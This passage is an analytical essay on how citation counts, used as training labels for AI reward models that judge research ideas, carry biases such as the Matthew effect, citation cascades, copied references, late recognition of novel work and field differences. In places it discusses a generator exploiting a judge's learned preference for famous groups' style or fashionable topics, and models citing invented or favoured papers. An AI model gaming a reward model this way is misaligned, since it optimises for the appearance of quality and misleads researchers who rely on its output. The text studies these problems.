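Researchers increasingly use AI systems to search the literature, and these systems' choices may add to the same feedback. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. The agents chose which articles to read in full. Some chose one after another and saw how many earlier agents had selected each article.

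In the main test, Chupilkin took 20 articles of moderate popularity and assigned them to ten pairs of groups of ten agents each. An article began with five invented selections in one group and none in the other. Agents chose it 60% of the time with the head start and 14% of the time without it. This effect is much larger than the effect of listing order on human readers. However, an agent gives up nothing by choosing from a menu, and the invented selections were the only sign of popularity the first agents saw.

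A separate experiment started every count at zero and compared 500 agents who saw earlier choices with 500 who did not. The articles' overall ranking was almost the same in both groups, with a correlation of 0.95. Agents who saw earlier choices selected fewer articles each, 14 instead of 17 on average, and fewer different articles as a group, 73 instead of 90. In this experiment, seeing earlier choices mainly strengthened preferences that the model already had. Those preferences matched citations only modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.29 when agents chose independently and 0.24 when they saw earlier choices.

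The citations in today's training sets come mostly from authors who chose their own reading. If researchers hand more of their literature searches to such agents, later training sets will contain more of this feedback.

### Luck becomes noise, but advantage can become a lesson

Tong and colleagues' judge reads only titles, abstracts and dates, so it can't learn to recognize when a paper was cited more because it happened to top a list one day. In training, this kind of luck is mostly what Bornmann and Leibel call noise.

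The judge's accuracy limits how much of this noise there can be. If luck alone decided 35% of the test pairs, even a perfect judge would get half of those wrong and score 82.5%. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7%, so luck alone can have decided at most about a third of the pairs. Its score on papers too new for the underlying model to have read gives nearly the same limit. Luck may decide a larger share of the training set, where the gaps between papers are smaller.

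Suppose a fashionable topic raises a paper's starting attractiveness from 10 to 11. In Price's model, it gets an average of only 52% of the pair's citations when paired with a paper that starts at 10. But among pairs whose citation counts differ by at least 30%, the fashionable paper has more citations 65% of the time. Luck still decides many individual pairs, but a judge trained on thousands of them will learn to prefer the topic.

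In Haque and Ginsparg's data, authors who submitted early to get to the top of the list also wrote longer abstracts, with a median of 1,177 characters compared with 1,014, and slightly longer titles. A judge trained on such papers could learn to favour long abstracts. These longer abstracts probably did belong to better papers on average, but a generator can lengthen an abstract without improving the idea.

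Famous groups may also be recognisable from their writing style or from their work on problems that require expensive instruments. If women and men in a field tend to study different topics, and women's papers receive fewer citations for similar work, a judge could learn to give lower scores to the topics that more women study, even without seeing authors' names.

Names may add little information beyond a paper's text, since Ajith and colleagues' forecasts improved only modestly when they included authors' publication records and papers' main references. Status may matter little for citations to AI papers, or the abstract may already indicate what kind of group wrote the paper. In the second case, leaving out the names would remove little of the bias.

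### Tong and colleagues' control tests

Tong and colleagues checked whether their judges had merely learned to recognise famous authors or popular topics, using two sets of test pairs that hold some of these advantages constant.

| | Author and institution control | Topic control |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 541 | 245 |
| What the two papers share | A computer science professor, arXiv subcategories and the quarter of publication | arXiv subcategories, year and similar content |
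| Minimum citation gap | 12, and half of the higher count | 32 |

The first set pairs papers linked to the same professor, using CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments that lists professors and their affiliations. The second set, described earlier, uses embeddings to match papers on content. Training on citations improved the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter judges on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points over the untrained models.

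Judges that had learned only to recognise a professor's reputation or a well-known department would be unlikely to make these gains, because both papers in the first set share the same professor or department. A preference for broad topics can't be the only cause either, because the papers in the second set are close in subject. Something else in the text predicts citations, and it may well include merit.

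The controls are incomplete. A professor may have led one paper and been a minor co-author on the other, whose lead author could be far better known. Two papers from the same group can also differ in how fashionable they are, even within a subcategory such as computer vision. The topic set matches content but not authors, so a famous laboratory's paper may be paired with an unknown one's. Neither set holds both content and authors constant, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias.

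Training improved the 4-billion-parameter judge by 20.6 points on the ordinary computer science test but by no more than 11.8 points on either control set. Some of what this judge learned may therefore have been the cues that the controls hold constant. The control pairs may also just be harder, particularly those with smaller citation gaps. The 30-billion-parameter judge gained 10.1 points on the ordinary test and shows no such drop on the controls, but the smaller judge supplied the generator's reward.

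More importantly, the tests show that the judges can manage without these cues, not that they ignore them. A judge that can compare two papers by the same professor on their content may still favour a famous group's style when the papers are by different people. The generator can exploit that preference because its ideas have no authors and don't have to match in topic or style.

Training on controlled pairs would address the problem more directly, but such pairs are scarce. Tong and colleagues could form at most 541 author-matched pairs from their sample under these rules without using a paper twice, while the judge trained on 720,341 ordinary pairs. Looser rules and authors from other fields would yield more. An easier check would be to rewrite the same idea in the style of a famous group, or add a fashionable term to it, and measure how much the judge's preference changes.

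## Citation cascades: claims repeated without being checked

In a citation cascade, papers repeat a claim because earlier papers made it, so references pile up while the evidence stays the same. This differs from the Matthew effect, which draws attention to particular papers that may be sound. Suppose a laboratory reports finding a protein in the muscles of five patients. A review cites the report, and twenty later papers cite the review. A newcomer now finds 22 papers that agree, although only one laboratory looked for the protein. In a reward model's training data, those 21 citations count as much as citations from 21 laboratories that had repeated the work.

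### How a hypothesis became a fact

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) reconstructs a citation cascade in research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. At least 200 articles had called it likely or certain that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscle. The belief guided research and treatment trials.

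Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the biomedical database PubMed and found 242 papers that discussed whether β amyloid or its precursor molecules are abnormally present in these patients' muscle. He collected every statement on the question and its references, a total of 675 citations. Of these, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

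He then compared ten papers that reported their own experiments. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, two probably reported mostly the same data, and none quantified how many muscle fibres were affected. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients between them and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients each had five or fewer affected fibres, in samples that typically contain thousands.

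The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, while the six contrary papers received about two each. Rivalry between laboratories can't explain this, because two of the contrary papers came from the laboratory behind the four supportive ones. After publishing one of those two, its researchers never cited it, although they cited other papers with original data on β amyloid 104 times. Nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary results.

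Review articles did much of the work of spreading the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of references that link one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the supportive paths multiplied 777-fold to 220,553, while the critical view had 28. Four reviews by the same research group lay on 95% of all paths. Paths multiply quickly, since ten papers that cite a review of four experiments create 40 of them without any new data. Supportive citations grew sevenfold, which is a more cautious measure of the cascade.

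Some authors also misreported the evidence they cited. One of the contrary papers found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

A related claim came to be treated as fact through citation alone. An early paper had suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later papers cited it but stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this claim, nine of them to papers that did not address it. He also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found selective or distorted citation in eight. One proposal justified its focus on β amyloid by presenting the timing claim as settled, although neither of the papers it cited had stated the claim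 so firmly.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim about β amyloid was true. He also chose the example himself, so it can't show how common such cascades are. But it shows how citation counts can favour one side of a dispute without anyone answering the other. If Tong and colleagues' judge were trained on a pair in which the supportive paper had 50 citations and the contrary one had two, it would learn to prefer the supportive paper. Removing reviews from the training set, as Kale and colleagues did, would not help much, because the reviews have already influenced which experiments later authors cite.

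### Copied misprints

Greenberg's case does not show how often authors cite a paper without consulting it. Misprints offer a rough way to estimate this. If a paper begins on page 1181 but dozens of citing papers give 1811, most of them probably copied the reference from another paper's list.

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, applied this reasoning to a celebrated 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations. They found misprints in 196 of the references to it, but only 45 different misprints. The most common one appeared 78 times. At least 196 − 45 = 151 of these authors had repeated someone else's error. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share of readers is:

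45 ÷ 196 = 23%

This is an upper limit, because some of the 45 may have copied the reference and mistyped it. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the paper in an existing reference list. The author consults the original with probability *R*, copies the reference otherwise, and in either case may add a new misprint. The model gives:

*R* = (*D* ÷ *T*) × (*N* − *T*) ÷ (*N* − *D*)

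Here *D* is the number of different misprints, *T* the total number of misprints and *N* the number of citations. For the 1973 paper, *R* is 22%. A correction for the limited number of citations lowers it to 17%, so they estimated *R* at about 20%. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they later extended the analysis to twelve famous physics papers and concluded that authors copy 70 to 90% of scientific citations.

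Copying a reference doesn't prove that an author hasn't read the paper. The author may have read it years ago and then copied the page number from a list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that not reading is the simplest explanation, but concede that they can't prove it rigorously. Their figures are better evidence of where authors get their references than of what they have read.

They tested three other objections:

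| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| Authors repeat their own misprints in later papers | Allowing for this raises the upper limit for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29% |
| Some misprints are easy to make twice by chance | A misprint with a 1-in-50 chance should appear about 4 times among 196, but one appeared 78 times |
| The citation database introduced the errors | Of 88 misprinted references they checked, 16 were correct in the original article |

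The reply about chance corrects a mistake in the original paper, which put the odds of repeating a misprint by accident at 1 in 10,000. A four-digit number with one wrong digit has only 36 possible forms. The conclusion holds even if the odds are 1 in 50.

Authors may be more likely to copy citations to famous papers without consulting them. Simkin and Roychowdhury's model implies that about four in ten authors who cite a little-known paper have consulted it, because it appears in fewer reference lists, so more of them must find it directly. Copying also provides a mechanism for Price's formula, because later authors have more chances to copy a citation that appears in more reference lists.

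Misprints are harmless in themselves, but authors can copy distorted claims in the same way. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned the hospital setting, according to research described in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025). Many of the others used the letter as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe.

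Chen and colleagues looked for the same kind of drift across the sciences. They matched 13 million sentences that report an earlier finding with the closest sentence in the cited paper, and a language model scored how well each pair agreed, from 1 (different claims) to 5 (the same claim). They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim, where one paper in each pair also cited an intermediary (a third paper that had itself cited the claim). Sentences from the papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average. When the intermediary had reported the claim loosely, later papers tended to do so too.

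A drop of 0.06 on a five-point scale is tiny, and citing an intermediary doesn't prove that an author relied on it. A low score can also reflect harmless summarising. The typical citation therefore loses little accuracy through an intermediary, and cascades like the one Greenberg described probably come from unusual chains in which successive citations distort the claim in the same direction.

### Which papers language models cite

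Authors now also get references from language models, and some don't check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were to non-existent works. These citations don't add to any real paper's count, but an author who leaves an invented reference in a paper has probably also cited real papers without checking them.

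In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which real papers a model would choose without the usual signs of status. They took 120 papers, each with between 50 and 500 citations, on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, invented new author names, shuffled the publication years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

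Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each received 120 prompts, half for a short review and half for a position piece. Every prompt came with 30 randomly chosen papers, of which the model could cite at most ten. The limit was necessary because in trials without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

For comparison, a program picked the same number of papers at random from the same lists. Its 12 most-cited papers, a tenth of the collection, received 15.6% of the citations. Each model's 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2%. At the upper end, that is about 30 citations per paper. An average paper appeared in only 30 lists, so the model cited its top papers nearly every time they appeared. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, which almost never happens under random choice.

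The eleven models largely agreed on the favourites, with an average correlation of 0.65 between two models' preferences. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same one. Using all eleven equally would remove only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists.

A simple text model that had not seen a given paper's results could partly predict its popularity with the models from its title and abstract, with a correlation of 0.47. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work. When Alemohammad and colleagues had the abstracts reworded, GPT-5 mini kept almost the same preferences, so it was responding more to content than to wording. The papers are public, however, so the models may have learned their reputations during training.

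Eight experts also completed 53 of the prompts together, and their combined choices looked random. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. But one expert did 41 of the 53, and careless choices would also look random. The comparison is good evidence that the models share a stable preference, but weaker evidence that careful human readers lack one.

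### Models criticise less than people do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Citing Less Critically*, 2026) studied what models write about the papers they cite. They used 1,746 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2025, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They removed 63,944 sentences containing citations, one at a time, and had six models write replacements with the same number of references. They gave the models the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side.

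Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work. A contrasting citation disputes a finding or names a competing method that the citing authors want to improve on.

| | Supporting | Contrasting |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 21% | 19% |
| Six models | 20–41% | 11–17% |

The models replaced 12.5 to 31% of the contrasting human sentences with supporting ones. Three people reviewed a sample of 90 original sentences alongside GPT-5.1's replacements and also judged the model's versions less critical. Giving GPT-5.1 access to web search made almost no difference.

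The models also tended to suggest more-cited papers than people did. Depending on the model, its suggestions typically had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people had chosen for the same kind of citation. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did. The models showed less self-citation bias, suggesting papers by the citing authors or their direct collaborators in fewer than 2% of cases, compared with 7 to 10% for people.

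The models had only three sentences of context, far less information than the author had, which may explain some of the lost criticism. Liu and colleagues could match only 40 to 82% of the suggested references to real papers, depending on the model, and left out the rest. Their experiment tests models working alone, whereas authors who use a model can reject its suggestions.

Evidence from actual papers, however, links language model use to citing less famous work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed researchers whose preprint abstracts began to show signs of model use. Compared with similar researchers who had not adopted the tools, they went on to cite work that was about four and a half months younger and had 2.3% less citation impact. They were also more likely to cite books. The data end in June 2024, the detection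 method is imperfect, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

These findings need not conflict, because authors in 2023 and 2024 probably used models mostly for writing and searching and still chose references themselves, while Liu and colleagues' models had to name papers unaided. Model use may also change how many papers authors cite. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* that, among 69,209 health informatics papers, those a classifier judged model-assisted cited more references than other recent papers. If that holds elsewhere, model-assisted papers contribute more than their share to citation counts.

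### A loop from generators to citation labels

If models propose ideas and also help to choose references, the citation counts in future training sets will partly record what models like to cite. A reward model retrained on those counts could learn this preference and pass it back to the generator. Researchers have measured only parts of this loop:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Generators learn from predicted citations | Measured: Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues trained such systems |
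| Models share a preference for certain papers | Measured by Alemohammad and colleagues, for one topic |
| Authors publish references that models supplied | Measured for invented references, but nobody knows the share of real ones |
| Models' preferences shift citation counts | Inferred; the small shift Kusumegi and colleagues found was away from highly cited work |
| A retrained reward model learns these preferences | Inferred from the fact that text partly predicts them |
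| The generator proposes more of what models cite | Inferred |

Even a small shift in citation counts could matter. Suppose two equally good papers, one on a core method and one on an application, receive 100 citations between them. Human authors would cite them equally often, but models cite the method paper 70% of the time. If models choose a tenth of the references, the method paper can expect 52 citations and the application paper 48.

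Tong and colleagues' filter would discard a pair with that gap. But citation totals vary by chance, and if each citation is an independent choice, about one such pair in nine would still pass. The method paper would have more citations in about 84% of those, so a slight advantage in citation counts would become a strong bias toward method papers in the labels.

It is less clear whether the loop would then strengthen itself. Alemohammad and colleagues ran twelve rounds in which papers written by the models joined the collection. The models agreed with one another less about these generated papers (a correlation of 0.20) than about the real ones (0.68), so different models might pull citations to generated work in different directions. Being cited never made a paper more likely to appear in later lists, so the experiment did not test the full loop. Researchers still decide which generated ideas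 to pursue, and their choices could weaken the loop.

Language models may already have influenced the citation-based labels, especially for papers published since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because anyone citing those papers could have used one.

Developers could look for this influence by training two reward models on the same papers, one on citations received up to 2022 and the other on later citations. Both would score the 120 papers that Alemohammad and colleagues used. If scores from the model trained on later citations matched the language models' shared preferences more closely, that would suggest those preferences had influenced the citation counts, although a change in human researchers' interests could produce the same result.

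## Papers recognised late

A paper's citation count also depends on when the citations are counted. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in plants in 1865, and biologists took 34 years to recognise its importance. A count taken in 1870 or 1890 would have made the paper look like a failure. Citation researchers use the term *sleeping beauty* for a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations.

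### Measuring the delay

*Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) gave these papers their name and described them with three measures. The depth of sleep is the average number of citations a year during the quiet period. An average of at most one is deep sleep, and one to two is less deep. The length of sleep is the length of that period, five to ten years in this study. The intensity of the awakening is the number of citations in the four years after that period.

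Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 were very rarely cited for ten years (a "deep sleep") and then received more than 20 citations in four years. Another 311 did so after a less deep sleep. In van Raan's fitted formula, doubling the citation rate after awakening cuts the number of such papers about a hundredfold.

The most extreme case was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a family of theories that extend Einstein's account of gravity. Excluding any self-citations, it received none in its first ten years and 64 in the next four. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon Romans had described, when string theorists were readier for it. A colleague of Polchinski's remembered the old paper, probably because Romans had written it at the same institute in Santa Barbara. No reader, human or model, could have predicted this from the 1986 abstract.

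Van Raan's cut-offs are arbitrary, since a paper with 10 citations in ten years counts as deeply asleep and one with 11 does not. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure without cut-offs, the beauty coefficient *B*. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year:

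*B* = the sum, over all years up to the best one, of (line − citations) ÷ (citations, or 1 if there were none)

Take an invented paper with no citations for four years and 20 in the fifth:

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Straight line | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Line minus citations | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

Every divisor is 1 except the last, where the gap is zero, so *B* = 5 + 10 + 15 = 30. A paper with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 citations follows the line and has *B* = 0. One with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20 has *B* = 4 + 8/2 + 12/3 = 12. Because of the division, even a few early citations lower the score considerably. Papers whose citations rise quickly and then level off have negative values.

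Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers and found no gap between the values for ordinary papers and those for sleeping beauties. Papers with a *B* of about 33 or more were in the top 1%, so the invented paper with *B* = 30 would just miss it. The highest values were in the thousands. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which introduced the statistical method called principal component analysis, began to be cited much more often in 2002. Citations to a 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide rose sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene.

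The 0.1% of papers with the highest *B* came most often from subfields of physics, chemistry and mathematics. Journals that cover all sciences, such as *Nature* and *Science*, also ranked high, followed by parts of medicine and statistics.

Researchers in other disciplines are often the first to recognise these papers. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest *B*, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own subject. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and network scientists adopted it as a standard example.

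A database that covers only one field can miss a paper's late recognition. Three *Physical Review* papers were among the 15 most extreme cases in the full data but did not stand out when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from the American Physical Society's journals. Li and Jacobson's arXiv-only counts have the same weakness, though arXiv covers more subjects.

Price's model of the Matthew effect can't explain these papers, because under that model a paper that starts slowly should keep falling behind. When Ke and colleagues reassigned the citations in the physics data using a rule like Price's, the extreme values of *B* disappeared. Usually something outside the citation record has to change before such a paper is recognised, such as the emergence of a new field where the old result is useful.

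### Are late successes too rare to matter?

Defenders of citation analysis can fairly reply that cases like Mendel's are very rare. Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better Late Than Never?* (2003), followed about 450,000 papers from 1980 for 21 years. They found 60, or about one in 7,500, that had at most one citation in the first three years but went on to receive at least 50, and at least ten times the average for their journal. When they instead required at most two citations in the first five years, they found 16.

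Of the 60, 13 were in physics and seven each in chemistry, engineering and mathematics. The paper concludes that late recognition is an exception in every field. Only 0.3% of papers with no citations in their first five years ended up with more than 15, compared with 25% of all papers. In 2004 Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, who had spent more than two decades collecting examples of delayed recognition, published an article on the same data titled *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*.

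Other counts also find that late recognition is rare, although the rate varies with the definition. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that 52 of 989,205 physics papers uncited for five years, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. In medicine, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of late recognition at about one in a thousand for a paper with few or no citations in its first five years. *On the citation lifecycle of papers with delayed recognition* reports that most papers uncited for ten years go into decline right after their first citation, which is often their only one.

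At Glänzel and colleagues' rate of one late success in 7,500 papers, about 190 of Tong and colleagues' 720,341 training pairs would include one. Even if all of those pairs were mislabelled, the judge would hardly change. But this estimate covers only extreme cases. Ke and colleagues found that delay varies continuously, so many more papers have a milder delay, and it matters whether the delayed papers share features that a reward model could learn to mark down.

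### Novel papers start slowly

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers tend to be recognised late. They analysed 661,643 research articles published in 2001 across all fields. A paper counted as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair added more to the paper's novelty score when the two journals had less in common.

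To see how the scoring works, suppose papers have cited journal A together with three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B with the same three journals 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap, is 0.81. The first paper to cite A and B together scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is low because A and B have already been cited with similar journals. One highly novel paper from 2001 found how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on the machinery that controls genes. It cited psychiatry journals alongside *Gene Expression*, made nine new pairs and scored 6.89 in total. It led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

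About 89% of papers made no new pair. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each subject highly novel and the remaining 10% or so moderately novel. They compared citations over windows of one to fifteen years, controlling for subject, number of authors, international collaboration and length of the reference list.

| Compared with papers that made no new pair | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
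|---|---|---|
| Odds of being among the 1% most cited after 15 years | 57% higher | 13% higher |
| Windows in which they were less likely to be in that 1% | Under 3 years | Under 5 years |
| When their advantage became clear | From year 4 | From year 9 |

Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of becoming hits, but that raises a 1% chance to only about 1.6%, so most still don't become hits. They are also riskier, with an 18% wider spread in citation counts and 15% higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle 80%.

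Like sleeping beauties, highly novel papers made their late gains mostly in other fields, where they had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited. In their own field they were at a disadvantage for the first seven years and did no better than other papers after fifteen.

Wang and colleagues point out that neither low nor high quality would explain both the slow start and the later success of novel papers. Novel papers also appeared in journals with lower average citations, but those in leading journals were also recognised late, so the choice of journal can't be the whole cause of the delay.

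The measure captures only one kind of novelty. A discovery made with a new instrument, for example, may cite only familiar journals. All of the results held in the natural sciences and engineering, but some did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, possibly because the database covers those fields poorly.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the most influential work combined mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones. Such papers were twice as likely to be highly cited. A citation reward therefore need not discourage all unusual ideas, especially if the rest of the proposal is familiar.

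Sleeping beauties are one paper in thousands, but Wang and colleagues found that about one paper in nine made a new combination, and that these papers as a group did worse in short citation windows. Unusual combinations often show in an abstract, for example when it mentions both a psychiatric drug and gene regulation. A reward model can learn this pattern from the text, but it can't learn anything from the isolated bad luck of a paper like Romans's.

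### Opposite winners

Tong and colleagues define impact over all future years, but their training labels stop at about the end of 2025. They counted citations to their 2025 test papers on 22 July 2026, when the papers were 7 to 19 months old. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were at a disadvantage at that age. A judge that marked down unusual work would probably have scored slightly better on that test.

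Tong and colleagues' definition can rank two papers if, after some year, one paper's expected yearly citations never fall below the other's. They call this assumption mild, and it probably is. But it sets no limit on when that year comes, so the other paper may be cited more for a decade before then.

Take two invented papers. Paper A is on a fashionable topic and paper B makes an unusual connection:

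| Year after publication | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A, citations in the year | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper B, citations in the year | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If A continues at one citation a year and B at 15, B's lead grows by 14 every year without limit, so B has the higher impact by Tong and colleagues' definition. Their label depends on when they count:

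| Counted after | Total for A | Total for B | Tong and colleagues' label | Kale and colleagues' classes (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 36 | 4 | A wins | High, Low |
| 5 years | 61 | 31 | A wins | Medium, Medium |
| 7 years | 66 | 60 | Pair discarded | Medium, Medium |
| 10 years | 69 | 105 | B wins | Medium, Medium |
| 15 years | 74 | 180 | B wins | Low, Medium |

The filter that requires a clear gap between the two papers' citation totals doesn't solve this problem. In the first two years the gap is enormous, so the pair passes with the wrong label. The filter removes the pair when the totals are close and readmits it only after ten years. Kale and colleagues' method of dividing by age puts A in the higher class at first, then puts both papers in the same class for years.

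Li and Jacobson's five windows all favour A, including the longest. They train their predictor on the average error over the five windows, so a mistake about the first year matters as much as one about the fifth. They include the short windows so that recent papers can contribute to training, though the predictor ranks papers better over the longer ones.

These curves exaggerate the problem, because most pairs of papers probably don't change places. Tong and colleagues' older papers have also had decades to do so, so some of their judge's training labels are correct for the long run. The judge may even have learned to treat old and new papers differently, because its training prompt included the current date and both publication dates. But generated ideas have no dates, so the judge has no basis for deciding whether to favour the idea that will lead after two years or the one that will lead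 after twenty.

Li and Jacobson's generator also restricts each idea to two papers from the same broad field, such as physics or computer science. In Wang and colleagues' data, 96% of the new journal pairs crossed subject boundaries. Some of those boundaries lie within a broad field, but the restriction must still exclude many of the combinations that succeed late.

### Longer windows, citation curves or acceptance

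The obvious remedy is to wait longer before labelling a paper. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that waiting five years would remove novel papers' disadvantage in reaching the top 1%, but that the advantage of moderately novel papers would show only after about nine years. Longer waits also make the training data older. Under Li and Jacobson's data split, a predictor trained in April 2026 learns its five-year estimates directly from papers published between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A fifteen-year window would require papers from 2011 or earlier, which are of little use for judging ideas about current language models.

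It is unclear how much less accurate a citation predictor becomes when its training papers are old. Li and Jacobson's correlations fell for test papers from 2020 to 2023. They attribute this to the rapid growth of computer science on arXiv, but accuracy within computer science stayed stable, and the decline came from physics and mathematics. Their training data always included one-year citation counts for fairly recent papers, so the result doesn't show how well a predictor trained only on old papers would do.

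Longer citation windows may also improve the labels only a little. Thelwall and colleagues found that extending the window from two years to five barely changed how well citations matched expert grades. The gain would be mostly in the minority of papers that are novel.

A second option, which Tong and colleagues suggest for future work, is to model how citations develop over time. In the invented example, B overtakes A in total citations only in year eight, but its yearly count is already higher in year four. In year five, B receives 12 citations and its yearly count is rising, while A receives 5 and its count is falling. A label based on year five alone, or on a curve fitted to all five years, would rank B above A three years earlier than a label based on total citations.

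Yearly counts are smaller than totals, so chance affects them more, and developers would have to discard more pairs as too close to call. Extrapolating citation curves also can't help with a paper like Romans's, which had nothing to extrapolate for ten years. Ke and colleagues note that standard models of citation growth don't predict late bursts. The method would work best for papers that rise slowly but steadily, which are probably a larger group than true sleeping beauties.

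Li and Jacobson's predictor could already give a rough forecast of how many citations a generated idea would receive in its fifth year. Developers would convert its four-year and five-year estimates back into citation counts and subtract the first from the second, although the difference would be more uncertain than either estimate. They could test whether ranking ideas by this forecast favours unusual combinations by first applying it to old papers whose later citations are known.

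The third option is to accept the bias against papers recognised late. Most papers reach their peak in yearly citations early, and a laboratory looking for projects for the next two years may care little about recognition in 2040. For that purpose, recent data are more useful than long citation windows. But this option rewards early uptake, and Tong and colleagues present their system as learning to propose ideas with long-term impact. For that aim, I expect labels from papers at least five years old, combined with yearly counts, to be the better compromise.

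## Field size and citation habits

Citation counts are not comparable across fields, even when papers are labelled years after publication. According to *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, five years after publication the median paper from 2009 had 4 citations in computer science, 9 in biology and 13 in environmental science. A paper with 9 citations was therefore typical in biology but had more than twice the median in computer science.

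Average citations per paper differ between fields mostly because of how researchers cite and which papers a database covers. A bigger field has more potential citers but also more papers competing for citations, and these effects cancel out in the average. Field size mainly affects the few most-cited papers.

### What sets the average

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, showed that the average for a whole field is a product of four numbers:

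average = growth × references per paper × share of references to the last two years × share of those that the database covers

Growth here is the number of papers published this year divided by the number published in the previous two years. With the 2004 figures for all journals in the database, the formula gives 0.537 × 31.6 × 0.159 × 0.843 = 2.27 citations per paper.

The number of papers affects the average only through that ratio, so doubling a field's output in every year leaves the average unchanged. If a field grows at a steady rate *g*, the ratio is (1 + *g*)² ÷ (2 + *g*), which is 0.50 with no growth and 0.58 at 10% a year. The average is therefore 15% higher in the growing field for as long as the growth rate holds.

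Real fields differ by far more than 15%. In 2004 the average impact factor was 0.56 in mathematics and 4.76 in molecular and cell biology. Althouse and colleagues found that the share of references covered by the database explained 46% of the variation between fields on its own. The length of reference lists alone explained 17%, the share of recent references 8%, and field growth less than 5%. Together the four factors explained 85%.

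Coverage matters this much because authors in some fields mostly cite works that databases leave out, such as books. History and biology papers each averaged more than 33 references in 2010. But *On the causes of subject-specific citation rates in Web of Science* (2014) reports that in 2000, humanities papers averaged only 1.66 references to other papers in Web of Science, compared with 16.87 for natural science papers.

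The same thing must happen in Li and Jacobson's data, which include only citations between arXiv papers. If two subjects have equally long reference lists, but 80% of the cited papers are on arXiv in one and 20% in the other, then other things being equal, papers in the first will seem to have four times as many citations.

### Size raises the ceiling

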